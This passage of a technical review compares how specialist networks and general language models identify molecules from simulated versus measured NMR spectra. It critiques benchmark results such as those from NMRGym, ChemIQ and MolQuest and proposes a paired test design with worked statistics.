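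The developers trained a separate version on each of three sets of spectra simulated with MestReNova (also called Mnova). The sets are SpectraBase (small molecules), USPTO (molecules from patented reactions) and SpectraNP (natural products). They then ran the USPTO version on two sets of measured spectra without further training.

| Test set | Spectra | Supplied with the formula | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
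|---|---|---|---|
| USPTO | Simulated | ¹H and ¹³C | 81.57 |
| SpectraBase | Simulated | ¹H and ¹³C | 72.04 |
| SpectraNP | Simulated | ¹H and ¹³C | 40.15 |
| SpectraBase | Simulated | ¹³C only | 30.28 |
| SpecTeach | Measured | ¹H and ¹³C | 56 |
| NMRShiftDB2 | Measured | ¹³C only | 21 |

The 21% accuracy on measured NMRShiftDB2 data is best compared with the 30% on simulated SpectraBase data without hydrogen spectra, because the NMRShiftDB2 test has no hydrogen spectra either. Removing them from the SpectraBase data reduced accuracy from 72% to 30%, so comparing the 21% with the 82% would be misleading. Even the comparison with 30% is rough, because SpectraBase molecules have at most 19 heavy atoms and those from NMRShiftDB2 have up to 35.

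The 56% on SpecTeach is the best evidence that training on simulated spectra can transfer to measured ones. SpecTeach comes from Van Bramer and Bastin's teaching collection, and its spectra still contain solvent peaks, impurities and baseline noise. But its molecules are easy, since 192 of the 238 have at most ten heavy atoms. ChefNMR had the right structure among its first ten answers for 79% of these and for 35% of the 46 larger ones. The developers removed USPTO training molecules from the NMRShiftDB2 test but describe no such step for SpecTeach, so ChefNMR may have trained on simulated spectra of some of the same compounds.

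### Results on NMRGym

In January 2026, Fang and colleagues reported how ChefNMR and several other programs performed on NMRGym.

| Program | Formula supplied | Top-1 (%) | Top-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMR-Solver, database search only | Yes | 17.92 | 36.48 |
| NMR-Solver, database search only | No | 6.27 | 17.37 |
| NMRMind | Yes | 15.49 | 34.03 |
| NMRMind | No | 11.75 | 27.00 |
| ChefNMR (large), fine-tuned | Required by its design | 1.93 | 5.66 |
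| NMR2Struct | No | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| ChefNMR (large), not retrained | Required by its design | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained network on new data, in this case NMRGym's own training set. NMRMind generates a SMILES string piece by piece, much as a language model generates text.

The highest score, 17.92%, came from NMR-Solver, which compares the measured spectrum with simulated spectra of about 106 million compounds and returns the closest matches. Simulated shifts are evidently accurate enough to pick out many of the right molecules, but the search can only find molecules that are already in its database. NMRGym and this database both draw on PubChem, so many of the test molecules are probably in the database. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the search would work on compounds that no database contains.

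On a subset of 6,329 molecules, Fang and colleagues also ran NMR-Solver's slower second stage, which modifies the candidates it finds. The full program reached 22.88%, compared with 15.66% for NMRMind.

### Why ChefNMR nearly always failed on NMRGym

Fang and colleagues attribute ChefNMR's score of 0.02% on NMRGym to the gap between simulated and measured data, but that is unlikely to be the main reason. The NMRShiftDB2 spectra are also measured, and ChefNMR solved 21% of those molecules from carbon data alone. NMRGym takes some of its data from the same database. If only 5% of its test molecules came from there and ChefNMR solved a fifth of them, it would score 1%, fifty times the reported figure.

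The input format is a more likely cause. NMRGym stores lists of shifts, but ChefNMR takes curves as input, so Fang and colleagues had to convert each list into a curve. They do not explain how they did this for ChefNMR. For some simpler programs, they replaced each shift with a bell curve about 0.12 ppm wide at half its height. The lines in ChefNMR's training spectra are 0.75 Hz wide at 500 MHz, or 0.0015 ppm. If ChefNMR received the same bell curves, the signals were nearly 80 times wider than the lines in its training spectra, and none was split.

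ChefNMR's wrong answers also point to a technical problem. Its first answers on NMRGym had an average Tanimoto similarity of only 3% to the right molecules, compared with 63% on SpectraNP, where it also got most molecules wrong. An average as low as 3% suggests that many of its outputs were not valid molecules.

Two other details may have reduced ChefNMR's score. NMRGym counts stereoisomers as different molecules, whereas ChefNMR's developers removed stereochemistry from their training data and grading. Fang and colleagues do not say whether they removed it before comparing answers. They also say they tested ChefNMR because of its results on SpectraBase. If they used the version trained on SpectraBase, its training data contained no sulfur, no halogens and no molecules with more than 19 heavy atoms.

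Fine-tuning on NMRGym should have reduced any mismatch in the data, but accuracy rose only to 1.93%. Fang and colleagues suggest that diffusion models learn slowly and may need about 10,000 passes through the training data. A simple check would be to give the original ChefNMR only the carbon shifts, which it accepts as 80 yes-or-no values, one for each range of shifts. NMRGym's lists provide the shifts needed to fill these in.

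### New scaffolds and larger molecules

NMRGym's test molecules have scaffolds that are absent from its training set. ChefNMR's developers measured the effect of new scaffolds separately, using simulated spectra for both training and testing.

| Simulated test set | All test molecules (%) | New scaffolds only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SpectraBase | 72.04 | 66.40 |
| USPTO | 81.57 | 67.78 |
| SpectraNP | 40.15 | 21.82 |

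Scores therefore fell by 6 to 18 points on new scaffolds even when the kind of data stayed the same. Other differences between the molecules, such as size, may have caused some of this loss. A developer who compared a random simulated test with a measured test of new scaffolds would wrongly attribute the whole difference between the two scores to simulation.

Molecular size also affects accuracy, but how much depends on the spectra supplied. On the measured carbon data from NMRShiftDB2, ChefNMR had the right structure among its first ten answers for 67% of molecules with up to 10 heavy atoms, 34% of those with 11 to 20, and 8% of those with 21 to 30. On SpectraNP, where it had simulated spectra of both kinds, it succeeded for 69% of molecules with 21 to 40 heavy atoms. The network can identify many large molecules, but they are much harder when the only spectrum is a coarse list of carbon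 shifts.

### How different are the spectra themselves?

ChefNMR's developers simulated spectra for the 238 SpecTeach molecules and compared them with the measured ones. They used cosine similarity,

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

where v and w list the heights of the two curves at each point. Two curves of the same shape score 1, and two that do not overlap score 0. The average was 0.743 for carbon and only 0.174 for hydrogen.

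The hydrogen figure looks alarming in large part because of the spectra's fine resolution. Each hydrogen spectrum has 10,000 points over 12 ppm, so they are 0.0012 ppm apart. An error of 0.05 ppm, the average for Jin and colleagues' shift-prediction program, would move a narrow line more than 40 points and leave almost no overlap with the measured line. Each carbon value covers about 2.8 ppm, so a similar error often makes no difference. The simulated spectra also assume a 500 MHz instrument, while most of the measured ones come from 400 MHz instruments, on which split lines are further apart in ppm.

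Fang and colleagues smoothed both Mnova's predictions and the shifts in NMRGym over about 0.3 ppm for hydrogen and found a similarity of 0.844. Their molecules differed from those in the comparison that gave 0.174, but the gap between the two scores shows how strongly the chosen resolution affects such a measure. A network that reads fine detail from a curve has to handle the mismatch behind the lower score, while a program that compares approximate positions avoids most of it.

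ChefNMR seems to fail more often when the mismatch is larger. Hydrogen similarity averaged 0.197 for the SpecTeach molecules it solved within ten answers and 0.119 for the rest. The difference is about three standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. But the unsolved molecules were also larger, and larger molecules have more signals that the simulator can misplace.

Solvent differences do not explain the pattern well. ChefNMR was trained only on spectra simulated for deuterated chloroform. On about 2,100 measured NMRShiftDB2 spectra with a known solvent, its first ten answers included the right structure for 26% of those recorded in chloroform, 32% in DMSO and 10% in methanol. If solvent mismatch were the main problem, accuracy should have been highest in chloroform. However, chemists choose different solvents for different compounds, so isolating the solvent's effect would require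 measuring the same molecules in several solvents.

### Is all of NMRGym measured?

Fang and colleagues describe NMRGym's spectra as experimental, but two of its eight sources raise doubts. One is CASCADE, which they cite as a program for predicting shifts with the accuracy of a quantum-chemical calculation. The other is NMRMind, whose collection of 2.25 million molecules they list as simulated in their overview of existing datasets.

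Both sources may also include measured spectra, and Fang and colleagues may have taken only those. They say they based their scripts for extracting data from the literature on NMRMind's methods, which could explain why NMRMind is in the list. But they do not report how many molecules came from each source or how they excluded computed spectra, so a small part of the benchmark could be synthetic.

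NMRMind is also one of NMRGym's sources. If NMRGym includes compounds that NMRMind's developers used for training, NMRMind had an advantage over the other programs. Fang and colleagues report no check for such overlap. They credit NMRMind's performance partly to its large simulated training set and partly to two-dimensional spectra. NMRGym contains no two-dimensional spectra, so these could have helped only during earlier training.

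Dropping the coupling constants made the test harder by an unknown amount. Fang and colleagues say they did so because public databases often lack these values and current models are generally not designed to use them. However, two recent models, NMRTrans and NMRPeak, do accept them. Running the test with and without the coupling constants, on the molecules that have recorded values, would measure the effect of dropping them.

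### Changing the training data

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic cross-modal learning for experimental NMR-based structure elucidation*, made a more direct comparison by changing the training data while keeping the network design and the test on measured spectra the same. They assembled about 1 million measured spectra from NMRexp and 0.8 million simulated ones from an existing dataset. They trained one network on simulated spectra and tested it on both kinds, then trained another network of the same design on measured spectra.

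The network trained on simulated spectra did far worse on measured ones, a drop that Xu and colleagues call severe but give no percentages for in the text. Training on measured spectra improved the result greatly, to 60.93% with both spectra and the formula. Their own program, NMRPeak, reached 71.29% on the same test, and 75.22% when it also predicted a spectrum for each candidate and used its match with the measured spectrum to rerank the candidates.

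These results are good evidence that training on measured spectra helps on measured tests. They do not show how much of the benefit comes from the spectra being measured, because the two training sets also contain different molecules. The molecules in the simulated set come from patents, while NMRexp and the measured test both come from journals' supporting information. A cleaner experiment would simulate spectra for the NMRexp molecules and train a second network on those.

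The 75% figure is also a generous estimate of performance in a laboratory. Xu and colleagues kept a hydrogen spectrum only if its hydrogen count matched the molecule's, which removed the many published spectra missing an OH or NH signal. They also excluded molecules with more than one chiral centre and split the data at random rather than by scaffold.

In a test that was close to paired, Xu and colleagues replaced the measured spectra of the test molecules with predicted ones and gave these to NMRPeak. Accuracy rose from 71.29% to 74.73%, and to 75.42% when several predictors each proposed a spectrum and another part of the system chose the best match for the molecule. They conclude that prediction removes experimental noise while keeping the chemical information.

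Another explanation is that the predictor and the solver learned the same regularities. Both trained on NMRexp and both divide the ppm scale into the same steps, so a predicted spectrum would suit the solver. This is the circularity problem described earlier for simulators and language models. In the 75.42% condition, the system also used the correct molecule to choose the spectrum, which gave the solver extra help.

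### Training only on published spectra

Yang and colleagues trained NMRTrans on about 190,000 molecules with measured spectra from supporting information. Given the formula and both spectra, it solved 42.81% of a test set of measured spectra. Its main technical feature is treating the peaks as an unordered set, because their order in a list has no chemical meaning.

Yang and colleagues did not train a version on simulated spectra, so we cannot tell how much of the 42.81% is due to the measured training data. When they retrained the rival programs on the same measured data, NMRMind scored 37.33%. The difference of about 5 points therefore reflects the design of the networks. Design also had a large effect in their other tests. Removing the order of the peaks from a standard network raised its accuracy from 27.28% to 33.36%.

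The difference between NMRMind's 37.33% here and its 15.49% on NMRGym can't show how much measured training data helps either, because the test molecules were chosen differently. Yang and colleagues split their molecules at random and excluded very complicated ones, whereas Fang and colleagues tested on new scaffolds and deliberately kept large natural products.

Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier result for NMR2Struct, whose accuracy fell from 69.6% on simulated spectra to 33.0% on 106 measured ones. ChefNMR's developers describe the 69.6% as top-15 accuracy, so it is not comparable with the top-1 scores above. Even after Yang and colleagues retrained NMR2Struct on measured spectra, it solved only 3.13% of their test set.

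Extraction errors may account for some of NMRTrans's failures. Yang and colleagues checked 100 compounds and their 200 spectra by hand, and report accuracies of 96.5% for compounds and 93.0% for spectra. An accuracy of 96.5% is impossible with 100 compounds, so the two figures are probably swapped. If so, 7 of the 100 compounds had an extraction error.

Datasets can be mislabeled in this field too. Yang and colleagues report that NMRTrans also beat NMRMind on a large dataset of several kinds of spectra, and they describe this dataset as experimental. *End-to-end molecular structure elucidation from multimodal NMR spectra images using vision transformers*, which uses the same dataset for training, describes it as simulated. The result is therefore better read as a sign that a network trained on measured spectra can also work on simulated ones.

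### Adding a few measured spectra

The program in that paper, NMRViT, divides a spectrum into patches and processes them much as an image-recognition network would. It performed clearly worse on the measured spectra of 226 molecules from Van Bramer and Bastin's collection than on simulated spectra. Fine-tuning on a small number of measured examples removed much of the drop.

This suggests that a network trained on simulated spectra learns chemistry that remains useful, and mainly needs to adjust to how real data looks. However, the spectra for fine-tuning and testing came from the same small collection, so the network may have adapted to one group's instruments and processing rather than to measured spectra in general. Fine-tuning on one laboratory's spectra and testing on another's would help distinguish these two explanations.

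A second test used two-dimensional HSQC spectra of 74 molecules from a database of human metabolites. The database supplied only lists of peaks, so the developers redrew the spectra from those lists and blurred the images slightly. The images contain measured shifts but no baseline noise from the instrument, so such noise cannot explain any drop in performance on this test.

NMRViT can also check its candidates against a separate chemical-shift predictor trained on measured spectra. This check improved its rankings before and after fine-tuning. A similar check also helped NMRPeak. Developers can thus use measured data to correct a network's choices without retraining the network.

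### From specialist networks to language models

When a network trained on simulated spectra fails on measured ones under otherwise equal conditions, the two kinds of data must differ in ways that affect that network's performance. This failure does not show that a language model that does well on simulated spectra would fail on measured ones.

The two cases differ in their training data. ChefNMR trained only on spectra simulated by MestReNova, so it could not learn how real spectra differ from simulated ones. A language model has probably trained on textbooks, tables of measured shifts and published peak lists. In ChemIQ, Runcie and colleagues used simulated spectra only to test such models.

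ChefNMR and language models also take different inputs. ChefNMR takes curves of a fixed length, and a change in line width may be enough to cause errors. A language model takes a peak list as text, in which a triplet at 1.28 ppm looks much the same whether a program or a chemist wrote it. Vague ranges and missing hydrogens may still cause errors, but ChefNMR's 0.02% is not evidence of how well a language model would handle them.

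Among the specialist results, NMRPeak's are the closest parallel, because the model was trained on measured spectra and then tested on simulated ones. Its accuracy was only about 4 points higher on the simulated spectra than on the measured ones. Even this is a loose guide, because the predictor that simulated the spectra had learned from the same measured collection as the solver. Spectra from an independent simulator, such as the one used for ChemIQ's questions, could produce a larger gap in either direction.

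## What language models score on synthetic and authentic spectra

General language models seem to do much better on simulated spectra than on authentic ones. In 2025, reasoning models at their highest settings solved 73–94% of ChemIQ's 46 small molecules, whose spectra Runcie and colleagues simulated. On MolQuest, which uses published spectra, the best of the 12 models that Han and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 52%. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only model in both studies, suggest that the size of the molecules contributes more to this gap than the difficulty of real data.

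### Gemini 2.5 Pro on both benchmarks

| Questions | Spectra | Correct | Score (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemIQ, up to 10 heavy atoms | Simulated | 43 of 46 | 93.5 | 82–98 |
| ChemIQ, up to 30 heavy atoms | Simulated | 10 of 50 | 20.0 | 9–31 |
| MolQuest, all data supplied | Published | 160 of 530 | 30.2 | 26–34 |

If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, Runcie and colleagues calculate the 95% interval as p ± 1.96 √[p(1 − p)/n]. For MolQuest this gives

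0.302 ± 1.96 × √(0.302 × 0.698 / 530) = 0.302 ± 0.039

For the small molecules, the formula gives an upper limit above 100%, so the table has the Wilson interval there, which cannot exceed 100%.

The model's score falls by more than 70 points from ChemIQ's small molecules to its larger ones, although both sets of spectra are simulated. It scores 10 points higher on MolQuest's published spectra than on the larger simulated molecules. This difference may be due to chance (95% interval about −2 to 22 points), and it is not evidence that real data were harder. MolQuest's compounds weigh 150–500 daltons, so most are larger than ChemIQ's small molecules. Size may therefore explain most of the apparent contrast between the benchmarks.

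These scores still do not isolate the effect of authenticity, because the questions differ in other ways.

| | ChemIQ, larger molecules | MolQuest | Probably easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional spectra | COSY, HSQC and HMBC | None | ChemIQ |
| Hydrogen signals | Exact couplings | Some ranges marked "m" | ChemIQ |
| Stereochemistry | Model told to omit it | Present in some answer keys | ChemIQ |
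| Length of the data | Long lists of links | Short lists | MolQuest |
| Choice of molecules | Five from each of ten size bands | Whatever the journals reported | Unclear |

The two-dimensional spectra should have helped, but they also made the questions long. Gemini 2.5 Pro used about 25,000 tokens on each of the larger molecules and 10,000 on each small one. MolQuest may also contain many fairly small compounds. The two records printed by Han and colleagues have 13 and 14 heavy atoms, about half of ChemIQ's maximum. If so, the easier mix of molecules could hide a drop in scores caused by real data.

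### Measured spectra of small and large molecules

If molecular size matters more than the origin of the data, models should also do well on measured spectra of simple compounds. Scores from two models allow a rough check. At its highest setting, o3-mini solved 74% of ChemIQ's small molecules. It solved about 72% of the NMR-Challenge problems when Sharlin and colleagues gave it the formula and both measured spectra. GPT-4o solved 20% of the ChemIQ set and about 29% of NMR-Challenge, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Neither model did noticeably worse on measured shifts, although the two sets contain different molecules and the NMR-Challenge tables contain little noise.

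*NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem* reports July 2026 results for newer models. Its agent is a language model that can call software in several steps. It receives the formula and peaks that software extracts from instrument files. The agent can reprocess the peaks and check whether a structure fits the formula, the hydrogen count and the number of signals, but it cannot write code or browse the web. The study compares it with two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, which can run Python but lack its special tools. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent.

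| System | Teaching collection (about 236 molecules) | Alberts set (15) | AstraZeneca set (34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 71.1 | 20.6 |
| Agent with GPT-5.4 | 80.4 | 66.7 | 7.8 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-122B | 55.0 | 35.6 | 2.0 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 62.3 | 40.0 | 12.7 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 55.6 | 24.4 | 6.9 |

All these spectra are measured, but the Kimi K2.6 agent's score falls from 81% on Van Bramer and Bastin's teaching collection, where most molecules have at most ten heavy atoms, to 21% on AstraZeneca's drug-like compounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell further, from 94% to 20%, on a set of entirely simulated spectra. Besides molecule size, the agents' scores drop because the AstraZeneca spectra contain more impurities and noise, and because the study counts every stereochemical error as a failure.

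On the Alberts set, graduate students scored 66.7%. The Kimi K2.6 agent's lead over them amounts to less than one molecule.

The study concludes that its special tools help because the coding agents consistently do worse. Excluding the Qwen agent, they did do worse on the first two sets, but on the AstraZeneca set Codex scored higher than the agent with GPT-5.4. The gap was less than two molecules, so neither system clearly won. Codex also used GPT-5.5, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tools from that of the model. The Claude Code figures are especially doubtful because the text says it completed only one full run, yet the results table gives a standard deviation of 29.5 points for its score on the teaching collection, which cannot be calculated from a single run.

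The agent's printed reasoning also includes problems that would not arise with a tidy peak list. While working on 2,4,6-tribromoaniline, it could not explain three regularly spaced carbon peaks near 82 ppm and considered whether they were artefacts. They may well have come from the solvent, since deuterated chloroform gives three evenly spaced carbon lines near 77 ppm, and a 5 ppm error in setting the scale would move them to 82. For diltiazem, a heart drug with 22 carbons, the agent received 29 carbon peaks. It suspected that some of the four near 40 ppm came from deuterated DMSO, but thought that two of them might belong to the compound. All four were probably solvent, because they are almost evenly spaced, as the solvent's lines are.

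Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Generalizable and Evidential Nuclear Magnetic Resonance-Based Molecular Structure Elucidation*, present another language-model agent, NMRAgent, intended to overcome two weaknesses of specialist programs. Database searches cannot identify molecules with new scaffolds, and networks that generate structures do not explain their answers. Some systems with a similar description contain no general language model. The "agents" in *Multi-Agent Closed-Loop Reasoning for Organic Structure Elucidation from Multimodal Spectra* (Xue, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) are networks trained on 100 million simulated and 1.6 million experimental pairs of spectra and molecules, so their results belong with those of the specialist programs.

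To measure how much tools contribute, testers have to keep the model and instructions the same. Asher and colleagues gave all their tool-using agents for mass spectra one system prompt for this reason. The version without tools needed its own prompt, which included an instruction not to rank candidates by how familiar the compound was. Claude Opus 5 still did far better on well-documented compounds, so the instruction did not remove the advantage of familiarity.

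### Reasoning settings and token limits

A model's score on the same questions can depend heavily on how long it reasons. Runcie and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with seven reasoning budgets, five of which appear below. The model often exceeded its budget.

| Budget (tokens) | Small molecules (%) | Larger molecules (%) | Tokens used, small | Tokens used, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 32.6 | 0 | 147 | 1,459 |
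| 4,096 | 65.2 | 2 | 4,506 | 4,318 |
| 8,192 | 89.1 | 18 | 9,829 | 23,461 |
| 24,576 | 93.5 | 20 | 9,816 | 25,402 |
| 32,768 | 84.8 | 20 | 10,282 | 25,421 |

The score on ChemIQ's small molecules rises by 61 points between the lowest budget and the best result, which is more than the 41-point gap between the best scores on those molecules and on MolQuest. A comparison of two benchmarks could therefore easily be wrong if the testers used different settings.

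The model used about 10,000 tokens per small molecule at each of the three largest budgets, and it solved 41, 43 and 39 of the 46 molecules. The differences are probably ordinary variation between runs. The often-quoted 94% is the best of these three similar runs, which average 89%.

Some models also failed to answer some of the long questions. At its highest setting, o3-mini at first answered only 26 of the 50 questions on larger molecules, and nine still had no answer after up to two more attempts. Runcie and colleagues suspect that its reasoning filled the available space. It solved three of the 41 questions it answered, so the missing nine probably lowered its score only slightly. DeepSeek R1 exceeded its limit of 32,000 tokens on 19 questions across the benchmark.

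A higher overall score on ChemIQ does not guarantee a higher score on spectra, which make up only 96 of its 816 questions. In the run that Blopig reports, GPT-5 raised the best overall score by about 14 points, to 70.2%, but solved only three of the 50 larger molecules. o3-mini also solved three, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten.

For MolQuest, Han and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 for every model, but they don't report reasoning budgets. The missing budgets matter most for GPT-5.2, which solved only 7.4% of the questions when given all the data. Only 24% of its valid answers had the right formula, although the formula was in the question. GPT-5, an earlier model, counted carbons almost perfectly on ChemIQ. DeepSeek V3.2 matched the formula in 16% of its valid answers without extended reasoning and in 82% with it. GPT-5.2's results look more like those of a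 model that reasoned very little, so its low score is weak evidence about its ability to interpret real spectra.

### Invalid answers and wrong formulas

The next table shows how all 12 models scored on MolQuest when given all the data. The first three columns come from Han and colleagues. Formula agreement is a share of valid answers only. The last column, calculated from the other three, is the share of answers with the right formula that also had the right structure.

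| Model | Correct (%) | Valid SMILES (%) | Right formula (%) | Correct, given the right formula (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 52.1 | 96.0 | 90.6 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.1 | 95.1 | 85.5 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2 | 87.7 | 71.6 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.5 | 97.2 | 56.3 | 52 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 20.6 | 71.9 | 75.1 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 20.4 | 56.8 | 81.7 | 44 |
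| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.6 | 95.1 | 42.3 | 44 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.6 | 86.0 | 23.0 | 49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.4 | 74.9 | 23.9 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.8 | 86.2 | 16.4 | 48 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.7 | 86.0 | 16.0 | 41 |
| Qwen3 Max | 4.7 | 89.6 | 13.7 | 38 |

Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy is 11 times that of Qwen3 Max, but the figures in the last column differ by a factor of less than two. Most of the spread between models therefore comes from how often they wrote a valid structure that matched the given formula. Counting the atoms in a SMILES string doesn't require a spectrum, and ChemIQ tests this skill separately with generated questions. A model may do badly on MolQuest because of a weakness unrelated to real data.

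The models may differ more in how well they read spectra than the last column shows. A weak model may match the formula mainly on easy molecules, or because it has already found the right structure. A tester could separate the skill of matching the formula from that of reading spectra by returning any answer with the wrong formula to the model and asking for another.

Invalid answers also affect comparisons between modes. GPT-5.2 gave a valid SMILES string in only 67.55% of MolQuest's interactive runs, so 172 of its 530 answers failed before the grader compared any structures. Its accuracy was 11.7%, but would have been 17.3% if the invalid answers had been right as often as the valid ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the interactive mode lowered accuracy by 8.1 points overall but by only 5.7 points among valid answers. These adjustments are probably too generous, because some invalid answers may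 be "UNKNOWN" replies to hard questions.

Answer formatting can distort a benchmark's total score without changing its results on structure elucidation. On ChemIQ, a better answer parser raised DeepSeek R1's overall score from about 24% to 50%, but its two scores on the spectral questions stayed at 76.1% and 4.0%. Nearly all the gain came from questions with numbers or atom mappings as answers. On the Free-Wilson questions without noise, for example, the score rose from 20% to 95%.

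### How close have researchers come to a paired test?

Han and colleagues argue that simulated spectra lack what makes real data hard, but their experiments do not test this claim because MolQuest has no simulated version of its questions. To test it, they would need to give the same models simulated spectra of the same 530 molecules.

The experiment by Priessner and colleagues comes closer. When given a correct starting guess, DeepSeek-R1 ranked the right structure first for 32 of 34 molecules with simulated spectra and for 23 with measured ones. McNemar's test suits such results because it uses only the molecules whose outcome changed between the two kinds of data. Let b be the number solved only with simulated data and c the number solved only with measured data. If the kind of data made no difference, each changed molecule would be equally likely to fall in either group.

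The totals do not give b and c, but b − c must be 9, and c can be at most 2 because the model failed on only two molecules with simulated data. If c is 0, the probability of a split at least this uneven is 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.004. If c is 2, b is 11 and the probability is about 0.02. The drop is therefore unlikely to be due to chance for any possible value of c.

However, the language model probably did not cause most of the difference in accuracy between simulated and measured data. Judging from the supplementary file by Priessner and colleagues, six of the 11 failures on measured data occurred because the candidates did not include the right structure. When the right structure was available, DeepSeek-R1 chose wrongly twice with simulated data and five times with measured data.

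Choosing from a short list is also much easier than proposing a structure. The AstraZeneca set in the agent study also has 34 molecules and appears to be the same set. The best agent solved about seven of them without candidate structures to choose from. Its peak lists were also less tidy than the hand-picked ones that Priessner and colleagues used.

### Designing a paired test

A better test would ask a language model to propose each molecule's structure itself, and would give it four versions of the data for each molecule to separate the main effects.

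| Version | How to prepare it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Predict the peak list from the structure | The cleaned version, for the effect of predicted shifts and couplings |
| Cleaned | Have a chemist remove solvent and impurity peaks and analyse each signal as fully as the measured curve allows | The simulated version |
| Published | Copy the list from the supporting information | The cleaned version, for the effect of vague or missing entries |
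| Raw-derived | Have software extract every peak from the instrument file | The cleaned version, for the effect of unwanted peaks and extraction errors |

The simulated list should omit the same exchangeable hydrogens as the cleaned one, so that the comparison does not also measure the effect of missing signals. Every version should have the same formula, solvent name, prompt and reasoning budget. Each question needs a new conversation so that the model cannot reuse an earlier answer. The chemist who prepares the cleaned list should not know the structure, or the list may contain hints. The test should include both small and drug-sized molecules, since the effect of real data may depend on size.

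Testers should also run each version at least twice. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 43 of 46 small molecules in one run and 39 in another with nearly the same amount of reasoning, so at least four outcomes changed although the data did not. Without repeated runs, a tester could mistake such variation for an effect of the data.

Suppose a model receives simulated and cleaned data for 100 molecules, with these results:

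| | Right with cleaned data | Wrong with cleaned data |
|---|---|---|
| Right with simulated data | 45 | 15 |
| Wrong with simulated data | 5 | 35 |

The model scores 60% with simulated data and 50% with cleaned data. The usual approximation for McNemar's test is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (15 − 5)² / (15 + 5) = 5

This is above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. If the same scores came from two separate groups of 100 molecules, the 10-point difference would have a standard error of 7 points and would not be significant. Pairing helps because the 80 molecules with the same result in both versions add no noise to the comparison.

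A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting such a drop needs more than 100 molecules. If ψ is the share of molecules whose result changes and d is the drop in accuracy, the required number is about

n = [1.96 √ψ + 0.84 √(ψ − d²)]² / d²

With ψ = 0.20 and d = 0.10, this gives 155 molecules. Dividing the 5% threshold by three, to allow for the design's three planned comparisons, raises the number to about 207. If 40% of the results changed instead of 20%, even a single comparison would need about 312. Two separate groups of molecules would need almost 390 each.

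Few existing collections could support the full test. Most molecules in the teaching collection are too small. The AstraZeneca set has suitable compounds, but 34 are only enough to detect a large drop, not a 10-point one. The full test would require gathering instrument files and published peak lists for many more drug-sized molecules.

A simpler version would use MolQuest's 530 molecules with both simulated and published lists. It would need prediction software but no new measurements. If a fifth of the results changed, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 5 points. It would not show whether the real shifts or the vague entries caused the drop, but it would directly test Han and colleagues' claim that simulated spectra make the task easier.

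## Generated and real data in benchmarks from other sciences

Nobody appears to have tested whether a general language model can, without help, identify the same molecules from simulated and from measured spectra. Benchmarks in other fields offer indirect evidence, because several contain both generated and real questions. Developers often combine the two because each has shortcomings. *CausalVerify* (2026), a benchmark of causal analysis, includes 259 economics papers, but such papers seldom come with cleaned data and a runnable analysis, so there is no exact answer to check against. Its generated datasets are less realistic but have exact answers, because the developers set the true effects.

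### SDA-Synth and SDA-Real

*Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a data-analysis benchmark with 6,000 questions about generated datasets (SDA-Synth) and 527 about real ones (SDA-Real). It covers biology, chemistry, environmental science, geography and physics, and has six types of question. Descriptive questions ask for a summary of the measurements, exploratory questions ask for patterns, and inferential questions ask whether a claim holds beyond the sample. Predictive questions ask for unseen values, causal questions ask for the effect of an intervention, and mechanistic questions ask for the process that produced the data.

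To build SDA-Synth, the researchers had GPT-4o propose scenarios, such as plants under stress, with variables, units and plausible ranges. The model then linked the variables in a graph and proposed an equation for each variable that depends on others. Software drew values for the starting variables, calculated the rest, and added measurement noise and irrelevant columns. Each of the 50 resulting datasets supports all six types of question. Real datasets seldom do, so when results on real data differ between question types, the difference may be due to the datasets used for each type.

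SDA-Real pairs datasets from seven existing benchmarks with new questions. In both halves, language models wrote the question templates and a program computed each answer from the data. Checks removed almost 1,200 candidate questions, about 15% of the total, mostly because they were ambiguous or did not match their dataset. Two of the seven sources, LLM-SRBench and DiscoveryBench, contain generated data. Shi and colleagues state that they used only real datasets, but their main text does not list which ones they took from each source.

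Fifteen models were tested on the 2,400 SDA-Synth questions kept out of training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of these models when the questions had no answer options.

| Question type | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM 5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 94.8 | 94.5 | 93.0 | 87.8 | 10.3 | 87.5 |
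| Inferential | 67.3 | 65.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 3.5 | 66.3 |
| Exploratory | 53.8 | 48.3 | 50.3 | 36.5 | 8.3 | 46.0 |
| Causal | 52.8 | 43.5 | 46.0 | 48.0 | 7.8 | 48.3 |
| Mechanistic | 47.0 | 35.8 | 45.0 | 30.3 | 0.0 | 52.8 |
| Predictive | 34.5 | 53.8 | 36.0 | 42.8 | 0.5 | 31.3 |
| Overall | 58.3 | 56.9 | 55.8 | 51.7 | 5.0 | 55.3 |

The paper charts the results of GPT-5.4, GLM 5 and the fine-tuned Llama on SDA-Real. The order of difficulty was broadly the same as on SDA-Synth, with descriptive and inferential questions easier than exploratory and predictive ones.

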